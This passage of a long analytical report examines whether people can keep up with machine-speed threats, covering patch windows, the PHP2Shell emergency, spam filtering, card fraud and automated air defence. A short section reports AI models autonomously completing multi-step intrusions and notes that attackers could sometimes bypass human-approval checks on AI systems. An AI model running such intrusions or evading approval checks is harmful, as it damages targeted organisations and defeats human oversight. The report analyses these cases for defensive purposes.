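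Reacting faster would not have helped the victims, because they did not know they had been breached. They needed records that went back further, and a way to monitor equipment such as routers, which usually cannot run security software. Over the longer term, the time that intruders go undetected has fallen a great deal. SecurityWeek gives a median of 146 days for 2015. Some of that drop may not reflect better defense, since ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment.

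Spies often gain more from patience than from speed, so the median is weak evidence that every attacker is racing and that every defender must race too.

### How long defenders have to repair a flaw

The exploitation window, the time between a software flaw becoming known and its use in attacks, appears to have closed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018. Kutscher puts the latest average at about minus seven days, so attackers typically start about a week before the fix is available.

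The average can be minus seven days even when defenders could have repaired many of the flaws in time. If attackers start using three flaws three days after the repair for each comes out, and a fourth flaw 37 days before its repair, the average is minus seven days. But a company that installs every repair within two days still avoids three of the four attacks. For the fourth, it needs some other protection, such as a network that limits what an intruder can reach.

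Microsoft (2026) counts differently. The summary of its annual security report gives a median of less than 24 hours from the discovery of a flaw in the wild to a working attack. The time from public disclosure to use in attacks is longer, at up to nine days. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) conflates the two by describing the 24 hours as the time to active exploitation. A defender who relied on that description would underestimate how long it usually had to respond.

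New systems may have no grace period. Microsoft found that the first attempt to attack a new cloud program comes a median of 5.3 hours after it is started, so the owner has to secure it before switching it on.

Defenders could not install every repair within hours. Researchers and companies published nearly 40,000 flaws in the first half of 2026, about 220 a day, according to Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026). But attackers use very few of them. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 flaws to its list of those known to be in use, roughly one for every 360 published in the first half of 2026. The two periods overlap only partly, and the list cannot include attacks that nobody noticed. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, also find that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws.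 A company that can identify those flaws needs to hurry with only a few repairs, but it has to identify them quickly, because most of the flaws on CISA's list were added within a week of disclosure.

Microsoft and Mandiant, like CrowdStrike, sell protection against the attacks they count, and each mainly sees attacks on its own customers. Their figures can show opposite trends. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that the share of intrusions Microsoft saw begin with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into letting an attacker in, rose from 7 to 23 per cent. In Mandiant's cases, phishing by email fell from 22 per cent in 2022 to 6 per cent in 2025, although phishing by telephone grew. The companies use different categories and cover different months, so their figures are a better guide to their own caseloads than to attacks worldwide.

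### Intrusions run by AI

Attackers who hand the work to AI gain more from doing more of it than from doing it faster. The state-linked campaign that Anthropic reported and the amateur's break-ins in the OALABS logs had already shown that an attack can need little human work.

According to Microsoft's summary, between April and June Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack, without human help, on a simulated company that had no defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute, which obtained a similar result, estimates that its own test would take a person about 20 hours. At that rate, five criminals working 40 hours a week could attack ten such companies a week by hand, while attacks run by software would be limited mainly by the price of computing.

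In July researchers documented the first automated ransomware attack outside a laboratory, which the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. Microsoft has since seen intrusions that resemble it. In all of them, the attacker came in through an internet-exposed service running software with known flaws. Updating the software or taking it off the internet would have stopped the AI at the first step.

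Such cases are still rare, and Microsoft says people direct most complex intrusions. The companies disagree about how much AI had already changed by 2025. In its announcement, CrowdStrike attributes the fall in breakout time to AI, but Hutchins considers that link unproven. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames the vast majority of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. Mandiant had some reason to say the opposite, since its parent company also sells AI defences.

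Figures for 2025 are a poor guide to late 2026, however. Microsoft's report covers the period up to June 2026 and, according to Coker, found attackers using AI to find passwords, move between machines and remove data in minutes rather than days. Models that anyone can download are about seven months behind the leading ones at this kind of work. If that gap holds, criminals will be able to run models as capable as those the laboratories tested in spring 2026 on their own computers between November 2026 and January 2027.

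### The PHP emergency

Some 70 per cent of websites depend on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 it had two flaws that could let an outsider run programs on a website's server, and attackers knew about them before most website owners did. Defenders had been warned about this situation.

According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the PHP Foundation, the small nonprofit that maintains the language, found one of the flaws in 2024 but stalled for months over the repair. This was the slowest part of the response, and it came when nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif worked out how, with help from AI. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how, over the following months, the foundation and others quietly arranged for the biggest web hosts to get the repairs early. The foundation announced the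 repairs to everyone else on 21 October in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026).

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, so either the secret had already leaked or someone had found the flaws independently. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the next day. Meanwhile, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had worked.

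A day after PHP2Shell was announced, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen a single attempt to exploit it succeed. By Mandiant's way of counting, the attackers had still won the race, because the exploitation window was minus four days. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, as saying that planners had expected the attackers to move much faster.

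By 26 October one laboratory's decoy servers and monitoring equipment had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher had also recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. No one had reported a wave of real break-ins.

There are at least two explanations. The largest hosts had installed the repairs before the rush, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker credits both and adds that the defenders were lucky. The difficulty did not slow experts much, since a researcher at another company built a working attack in less than a day. The security company Trail of Bits said it had one that worked on servers with ordinary settings, but kept it private. Nobody knows how the week would have gone if a criminal had released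 a similar attack on the first morning.

Japanese banks and airlines gained time by taking services offline, and other organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, did so by temporarily limiting access to their sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of break-ins cannot settle that, because successful precautions would have produced the same result. Defenders can withdraw services without being as fast as the attacker, but if a bank keeps its website closed long enough, the closure will cost more than a break-in would.

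The foundation left the repair of a third flaw for a routine release because it judged that the flaw was dangerous only with a very unlikely combination of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). One of the urgent repairs was incomplete, and the foundation had to correct it in November along with other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Many owners had not installed the first repairs by the end of October, so attackers who took longer to build a working program would still have found targets.

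### Automated defence and its mistakes

Software can disconnect machines and lock accounts, as Hutchins recommends, or block the address an intruder is using, as Blake describes. Automatic updates also work without waiting for a person, installing fixes on every customer's machine.

The main danger is that a mistake spreads as fast as the protection. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. That is more than 100 times as many as Slammer is known to have infected. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next few days.

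Repairs happened at human speed. A crashed computer could not download a correction, so in many cases a technician had to start it in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If that took 15 minutes a machine, the whole job would have taken more than two million hours of work.

A mistaken lockout usually affects one employee, and different companies' mistakes happen at different times, whereas a mistaken update affects every customer at once. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 per cent of the machines first and waited an hour, it would have limited the damage to about 85,000 computers. The other 99 per cent would have gone without the new protection for that hour, which is a small risk on most days but a large one during an attack like Slammer. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages.

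Hurried repairs can also do damage when people install them. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US director of national intelligence had blamed patching for an outage at the National Security Agency, which has some of the best security staff in the world. At the time, organisations were rushing to repair flaws that AI had found.

Requiring a person to approve each action is not a reliable remedy. Microsoft's testers attacked AI systems that asked for human approval and found that people sometimes ignored the requests and that attackers could sometimes bypass them. A technician who approves hundreds of updates a week is unlikely to notice the one that will crash the company's computers. Testing each update on a few machines first would reveal the problem without relying on the technician's attention.

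### Working by hand after an attack

Organisations that have lost their computers show how long people can manage without them. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours.

The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to a destructive worm in June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had rebuilt its network in ten days, and that volumes had fallen by only 20 per cent because staff had improvised. The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro switched many plants to manual operation after a ransomware attack in March 2019, and its metal-shaping division ran at about half its usual capacity in the first days. Ireland's health service needed more than four months to get all its servers working again after an attack in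 May 2021. Its staff fell back on pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments.

None of these organisations collapsed, so they depended less on their computers than pessimists might expect. But they were all trying to restore those computers, and a company that worked by hand permanently at half its normal output would probably lose its customers. The work they did by hand was also moving goods and treating patients, not defending their networks, and they weren't racing the attackers, who had already done their damage.

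Lohn warns that automation can erode the skills and equipment people need to work by hand. How long they have to work that way depends largely on whether the organisation can restore its files, and Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now try to destroy the backups. A company can protect itself by keeping backups that nobody can alter and that an intruder cannot reach with a stolen administrator password.

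### Which tasks need machine speed

A defender needs machine speed where harm can spread within seconds. The clearest cases are disconnecting an infected machine, cancelling a stolen password and blocking a worm. Even then, software has to act alone only for a short time. For example, it could disconnect an employee's computer at once, and an analyst could decide within 15 minutes whether to keep it disconnected. A false alarm would interrupt the employee's work for at most 15 minutes, and a real intruder could not spread from that computer during the review.

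Defenders usually have hours or days to choose which flaws to repair first. AI can sort through the 220 new ones a day, and people can still decide which repairs justify the risk of an outage. Defenders often have time for larger decisions too, such as whether to shut down part of a business. One of the faster ransomware groups in Microsoft's report took about 24 hours to go from its first break-in to locking the victim's files.

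Defenders do not need quick reactions to search for a spy who has been present for four months or to remove access that employees no longer need. This slower work may prevent more harm than faster containment would. Microsoft's testers, explaining how they break into companies through accounts and passwords, wrote that "most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI". The usual fault was that too many people had too much access all the time.

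Most defenders probably cannot give up automatic disconnection unless their networks prevent a fast intruder from spreading. They could put people back in charge of most other tasks without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Some of CrowdStrike's customers might have benefited from having a person check the faulty July 2024 update before it was installed.

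## Can people handle the volume? Evidence from spam, bots and payment fraud

Email providers could not hire enough people to sort spam, which made up 45 per cent of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Google said in 2023 that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If reviewers took ten seconds over each, as in the earlier example, Google would need about 5.2 million of them on duty every day.

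Speed matters much less in spam filtering than in trading, because an email that arrives a few seconds late does no harm. Estimates of the volume of spam differ because each company sees only its own customers' mail. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) classes one in three of the 3.1 billion messages sent in January 2026 as spam or malicious. Barracuda sells protection against spam, but even a lower share would be far more than people could read.

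### How a spam filter weighs words

Early spam filters looked for words such as "Viagra". Spammers soon wrote "V1agra" instead (MCPmag, *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, 2003). The filters also caught legitimate mail that contained a listed word. Journalists had particular trouble because press releases read much like spam.

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind before he tried statistics. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he describes collecting about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, then using software to count how often each word occurred in each collection.

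Suppose "prize" occurs 180 times in the spam and 10 times in the honest mail. Graham doubles the honest count to 20, which makes the filter less likely to discard a real message. The word's spam probability is then 180 ÷ (180 + 20), or 0.9. Suppose "claim" scores 0.8 by the same method, and "Tuesday", which is more common in honest mail, scores 0.1.

For a message containing "prize" and "claim", the filter multiplies the two spam probabilities, 0.9 × 0.8, to get 0.72. It also multiplies the two honest-mail probabilities, 0.1 × 0.2, to get 0.02. The message's spam probability is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. Graham treats anything above 0.9 as spam, so the filter blocks it. If the message also contains "Tuesday", the two products become 0.072 and 0.018, the spam probability falls to 0.8, and the message gets through.

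This is a simple use of Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability as evidence comes in. Graham's real filter uses the fifteen words in each message whose scores are furthest from 0.5, and few messages end up near the threshold. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. A rule that blocked every message containing "click" would have caught about 80 per cent of his spam but also blocked 1.2 per cent of his legitimate mail. However, Graham tested the filter only on his own mail, and in *Plan for Spam FAQ* he worries that this mail might be unusually easy to sort because it is full of references to programming.

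Graham expected spammers to adapt, but he thought a filter that kept learning from new mail could keep up. Once spammers write "V1agra", the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because honest senders never use it. Padding a message with random words should not help much, since neutral words are seldom among the fifteen the filter uses to judge a message. A spammer needs words that are common in the recipient's honest mail, as "Tuesday" was above, and these differ from person to person. One message got past Graham's filter by luck, because it mentioned programming languages he used and contained the name of a friend.

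Spammers still pad their messages with harmless text. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers hid the padding where filters would read it but recipients would not see it. The messages got past both older filters and filters that use AI.

### Why the spammers did not give up

Graham hoped that good filters would eventually put spammers out of business. He estimated that at best 15 people in a million responded to a spam message. If filters block 99.5 per cent of messages, a spammer has to send 200 million to get the same 15 responses. Some businesses would then give up, but sending is so cheap that others can send more. Recipients bear most of the burden. If a million people each spend one second deleting a message, they lose 278 hours in total.

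Filters kept email usable, but spammers kept sending spam. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. At 15 billion blocked messages a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still let about 15 million through.

AI now writes much of this mail. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Wang (2025) reports on a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, which found that AI wrote 51 per cent of spam in April 2025. That figure is probably out of date. For emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, the share was only 14 per cent. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a machine wrote a given email, so the researchers first tested their detection software on messages from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. The sample consisted of emails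 that Barracuda had caught, so the study did not measure AI's share of those that got through.

AI has not much increased the volume of spam, because spammers could already send as many messages as they liked. They use AI to correct their English and to produce many versions of one message, which makes it harder for filters to recognise copies. According to *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025), the researcher Asaf Cidon is not worried about this as long as the spam remains text.

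The number of phishing sites, fake websites that collect passwords and card numbers, has not risen to an unprecedented level either. The industry group APWG (2026) recorded 1,069,681 in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 12,000 a day. June's total was the highest since April 2023 but still 29 per cent below that month's, which was recorded less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

### Bots at the login page

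Thieves use bots, programs that act as website users, to try passwords stolen from one site on others. Suppose a thief has a million email addresses with their passwords, and one owner in 200 uses the same password at a certain shop. The bot will get into 5,000 of the shop's accounts. A person taking 20 seconds per attempt would need about 5,600 hours to try the whole list, nearly three years of full-time work. Locking an account after several wrong guesses does not help, because the bot tries each account only once.

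The shop can ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's phone, so that a bot can't log in with stolen passwords alone, however many it tries. Hutchins recommends this kind of preparation for company networks. But it makes logging in slower for customers, and many websites have relied on CAPTCHAs instead. These puzzles are meant to tell people from machines, for example by asking visitors to read distorted letters or pick out the pictures that contain a bus.

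Machines overtook people at solving CAPTCHAs some time ago. Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 of them. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50 to 84 per cent of the time. Bots described in earlier research took less than a second and were right 99.8 per cent of the time, so a website that required a correct answer would have blocked a larger share of people than of bots. Attackers without such a bot could pay people to solve the puzzles, which cost about a dollar per thousand around 2010.

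Picture puzzles did not last much longer. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) used software to solve every puzzle they were shown by a widely used Google system. They also found that the system relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history, so the puzzles may have done little to keep bots out. In 2026 AI agents can operate an ordinary web browser, and a puzzle hard enough to stop them would probably stop most customers too.

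Websites therefore judge visitors more by their devices, network addresses and past behaviour. They also have a new reason to let some bots in, since a customer may send an AI agent to buy a train ticket and a site that blocked every bot would lose the sale. Sites need to know whether a visitor is honest, and being human is no longer a good sign of that.

Detecting bots by their patterns works until their makers change those patterns. Researchers working with Twitter spent about $5,000 on some 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers, and built software that recognised other accounts made in the same way. Just after Twitter acted on the results, 90 per cent of the fake accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to 50 per cent.

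### Scoring a card payment

Checks for card fraud must be fast as well as numerous, because a shop cannot keep its customers at the till while a clerk studies each payment. The shop's bank sends a request through a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) lists some of what the issuing bank can take into account, including the amount, the country, the type of shop and how much money the customer has. The issuing bank then approves or refuses the payment, and the money moves later, typically within about a day.

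Fraud software combines such details into a score, much as a spam filter combines words. An expensive purchase abroad might raise the score, and an earlier purchase from the same shop might lower it. The bank refuses payments above a certain score, and may ask for a code from the customer's phone if the score is slightly lower. Mastercard said in 2024 that its software could assess a payment in less than 50 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time a person needs to press a button.

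Honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so most of the payments that fraud-detection software stops are honest, even when the software is accurate. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and the software stops 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the honest ones, it stops 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones.

| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent payments** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
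| **Honest payments** | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 stopped payments, or about 8 per cent, are fraudulent. The software stops 11 honest customers for every thief.

If the average fraud is £100, the software prevents £90,000 of losses, so it is worth using only if each false alarm costs less than about £9. A customer whose card is wrongly declined may switch to another bank's card, and the shop may lose the sale. The bank bears only part of that cost, so it may stop more payments than its customers and the shops would like.

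Suppose the bank makes the software more lenient, and it then stops 700 fraudulent payments and 999 honest ones. Thieves get away with another £20,000, but 8,991 fewer honest customers have a payment refused. The change is worth making if a false alarm costs more than £2.22. People at the bank have to decide what an embarrassed customer's time and goodwill are worth, because better software can't settle that.

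They cannot look into every alarm themselves, though. At five minutes each, the original 10,890 would take 114 analysts a full day. Banks often text the customer instead to ask whether the payment is genuine. A person still decides each case, but the bank has spread the work over thousands of customers, who each have only one payment to check.

### Music that almost nobody hears

The French music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all its uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The share was roughly 10 per cent in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). If the average track lasts three minutes, listening to one day's AI-generated uploads would take about 4,500 hours.

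Even with enough listeners, Deezer could not rely on their ears. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people that it commissioned, 97 per cent could not tell which of three songs were AI-generated. Deezer's software instead looks for traces that AI music generators leave in the sound, which people usually cannot hear. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives its error rates. The software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag at most nine human ones. Almost every flag would be right, unlike the bank's alarms, partly because AI tracks are so common. (Deezer sells this software to other companies, so it has an interest in reporting good results.)

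AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening on Deezer, but up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across the whole catalogue. Streaming services pay for music by number of plays, so a fraudster can upload tracks and have bots play them. Having many tracks helps because ten plays each of 100,000 songs look less suspicious than a million plays of one. The law firm Venable (2026) cites a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty in 2026 to a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, and another streaming service that removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months.

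Deezer does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. This works however many tracks are uploaded, provided that Deezer can recognise the fake listening. It also leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, which partly explains why so few people hear them. The listening figures are therefore a poor guide to how popular AI music would be if Deezer promoted it. In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

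### Thirteen banks

Spammers who sell goods have to get paid, and this gave researchers a way to fight spam without sorting email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the trade from the advertisement to the delivered parcel. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, and their software visited the websites behind 98 per cent of them. They concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and identified 45 sales organisations. These organisations run online shops and handle the payments, while independent spammers advertise the shops for a commission, typically 30 to 50 per cent of each sale.

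The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card for each, and the card issuer told them which bank was collecting the money. Seventy-six purchases got far enough to identify the bank, and only 13 banks were involved. Three of them handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them.

A small number of suppliers is a bottleneck only if customers cannot easily find another. One Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the spammers' web addresses, but the spammers could buy new ones elsewhere for less than a dollar each. Arranging an account for taking card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept their business. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that accepted it. Investigators could identify a shop's new bank by making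 a purchase, which takes less time than opening an account, so the defenders would be faster.

Card networks and brand owners soon targeted the same bottleneck in a different way. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011 and threatened banks with larger fines. Brand owners began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which pressed the sellers' banks to act. McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, tracked 40 sales organisations over two years through 429 successful orders, and obtained data on about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint. Losing an account was expensive because banks commonly held back a tenth of a risky seller's income for three to six months, and a seller could forfeit more than $1 million.

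The campaign devastated the trade in pirated software. From November 2011 one large software maker, which Savage (2013) identifies as Microsoft, pursued every seller it could find and complained again whenever one opened a new account. Savage reproduces notices in which sellers told their spammers that the bank had frozen their accounts. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one spammer wrote, using the trade's name for such software. A week later the same spammer wrote that all the sellers had closed, though two had stayed in business by dropping the software maker's products.

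Online pharmacies were harder to shut down. After a complaint ended a pharmacy's account, McCoy and colleagues could make no further purchase from that seller in 4 of 32 cases, or 13 per cent. When an account fell out of use without a complaint, the figure was 18 per cent. Complaints mostly drove pharmacies to new banks, at some cost, without closing them. By 2012 about 70 per cent of the pharmacies' card payments were falsely described, for example as cosmetics or groceries, up from roughly 10 per cent two years earlier. Some pharmacies replaced branded drugs with generic versions so that the brand owners would have no grounds for complaint.

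The pharmacies also began to suffer from false alarms. To keep investigators out, some telephoned new customers or demanded photographs of their identity documents, but these checks mostly stopped people who wanted to buy. One spammer reported that only about 10 per cent of his orders were still going through.

Both studies followed payments and did not measure whether people received less spam. The method also fails against criminals who do not need a card account. Phishers steal passwords without selling anything, and phishing makes up nearly half of the malicious email that Barracuda sees. Pirated-software sellers who turned to Bitcoin in 2012 had little success, but ransomware gangs now collect large sums in cryptocurrency. The software campaign still shows that defenders can win without matching an attacker's volume. Spammers sent hundreds of millions of advertisements for these goods,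 while a small team could place 429 orders by hand.

### The work left to people

Email providers and card issuers are less able to return to human speed than most of the traders and security teams described earlier. They cannot go back to human checking alone, and spammers and thieves have no reason to slow down with them. But people still make many of the decisions that guide the software.

Some of those people are ordinary users. Graham wanted every email program to have two delete buttons, one for unwanted mail and one for spam, so that the filter could learn from each person's choices. Managers set the broader rules. At Deezer, they decided to keep AI music available but not recommend it, and they plan to let each listener exclude it from searches by the end of 2026.

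People also hear appeals, which are far fewer than the original decisions. If one in ten of the 9,990 honest customers in the card example calls the bank, and each call takes five minutes, 11 employees can answer all the calls in a day. Where the law lets a bank delay a suspicious transfer, its staff may have longer to investigate.

Appeals correct only the mistakes that people notice. A customer knows at once when a shop refuses her card, but she may never learn that a job offer went into her spam folder. Graham saw that better filters make such mistakes harder to notice, because people stop checking what the filter has caught. Attackers can also automate their appeals. If a fraudster's software sends the bank 10,000 plausible complaints, the 11 employees will need software to sort those too.

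Unfamiliar frauds also need human attention, because software trained on past cases may have nothing to compare them with. Levchenko and colleagues used software to group millions of web pages by similarity, but they had to write the rules linking shops to particular sellers by hand. They drew on criminals' forum discussions and on the products that arrived in the post. Pills from different sellers sometimes came from the same supplier in India, which email filtering could not have revealed.

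## Can people stay in charge of machines they cannot keep up with? Air defence, drones and trading crashes

Air defence crews let machines fire on their own because some missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. They do this even though shooting down the wrong aircraft can't be undone, unlike a bank's wrongly refused card, which a phone call can fix. The crews try to stay in charge by setting limits before an attack and keeping a way to stop the weapon during it.

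### Why some weapons fire on their own

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. If a ship's radar stands 16 metres above the water and the missile flies at 4 metres, the radar can first detect it about 25 kilometres away. The US Navy's last defence against such missiles is Phalanx, a gun with its own radar. It fires about 75 rounds a second and can hit a missile within roughly 1.5 kilometres. The table shows how much time a ship has left at each distance.

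| Speed of missile | From first sight (25 km) | Within the gun's reach (1.5 km) |
|---|---|---|
| **300 metres a second** | 83 seconds | 5 seconds |
| **700 metres a second** | 36 seconds | 2 seconds |

A crew facing the slower missile has more than a minute to work out that it is under attack, but it cannot approve individual shots in the last five seconds, when the gun has to aim, correct its aim and turn to the next missile. Crews therefore decide earlier, by switching Phalanx to an automatic mode in which it fires at anything that moves like an incoming missile. Leaving that mode off can be fatal, as it was in May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby, and killed 37 sailors.

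Larger American warships carry Aegis, a system that links radar to longer-range missiles and can run with more or less human involvement. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019), a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission before each deployment and writes several "packages" of automatic behaviour, one of which the captain can activate when needed. The board might spend days arguing over what should count as a threat near a busy air route, and the captain can then apply its decision in seconds.

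People who approve each shot make fatal mistakes too. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain gave permission to fire after crew members told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

The US Army's Patriot missile system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer told him the contractor had adapted the rules for the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads. Safeguard was meant for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where a wrong shot would have mattered little compared with a missed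 warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot crews fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to approve each one.

### Two friendly aircraft

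On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew's rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Register (2004) reports that a British inquiry blamed a fault in the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly. The inquiry also criticised inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

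As a safeguard, commanders then put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

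The officer had a stop control, and he released it without realising what would follow. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

Such accidents were likely even with an accurate machine because there were so many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. If each sortie was one chance to make a mistake, Patriot avoided it 99.995 per cent of the time. Yet two of its 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. Even if Patriot had been ten times as accurate, it would have had nearly a one in five chance of shooting down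 a friendly aircraft in a war of that size. The same arithmetic applies to banks when most of the payments they stop are honest.

The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage. But it found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, whereas Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed badly, as it had in many exercises, and some batteries had poor links even to their own headquarters.

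### The difficulty of watching a machine

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that this is possible. People pay less attention when a machine has worked well for a long time. They also lose track of what it is doing, so they need time to understand a problem before they can correct it.

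Hawley had written most of this in a 1992 paper that an Army investigator later told him had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But after the first Gulf War, the Army cut its crews' training and gave the job to less experienced soldiers. Training consisted largely of drills with known answers. Hawley argues that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control and somebody is sitting at the screen.

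His team recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, and the Defense Science Board agreed. The Army began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script, and that the Army still reassigned people before they became truly proficient.

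After the F-18 incident, Patriot crews came close to returning unilaterally to human speed. The Air Force, which directed them, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Approval would often have taken longer than a ballistic missile's flight allowed, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting, so the order did no harm. If it had applied from the start, some of the nine earlier missiles might have got through.

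Hawley still wants automatic air defence against large missile attacks, and warns that crews who distrust the machine can interfere too much. He thinks crews should learn from experience when to trust it and when to check it. That takes years of practice with hard cases, so an army that wants human supervision has to invest more in its people as it automates.

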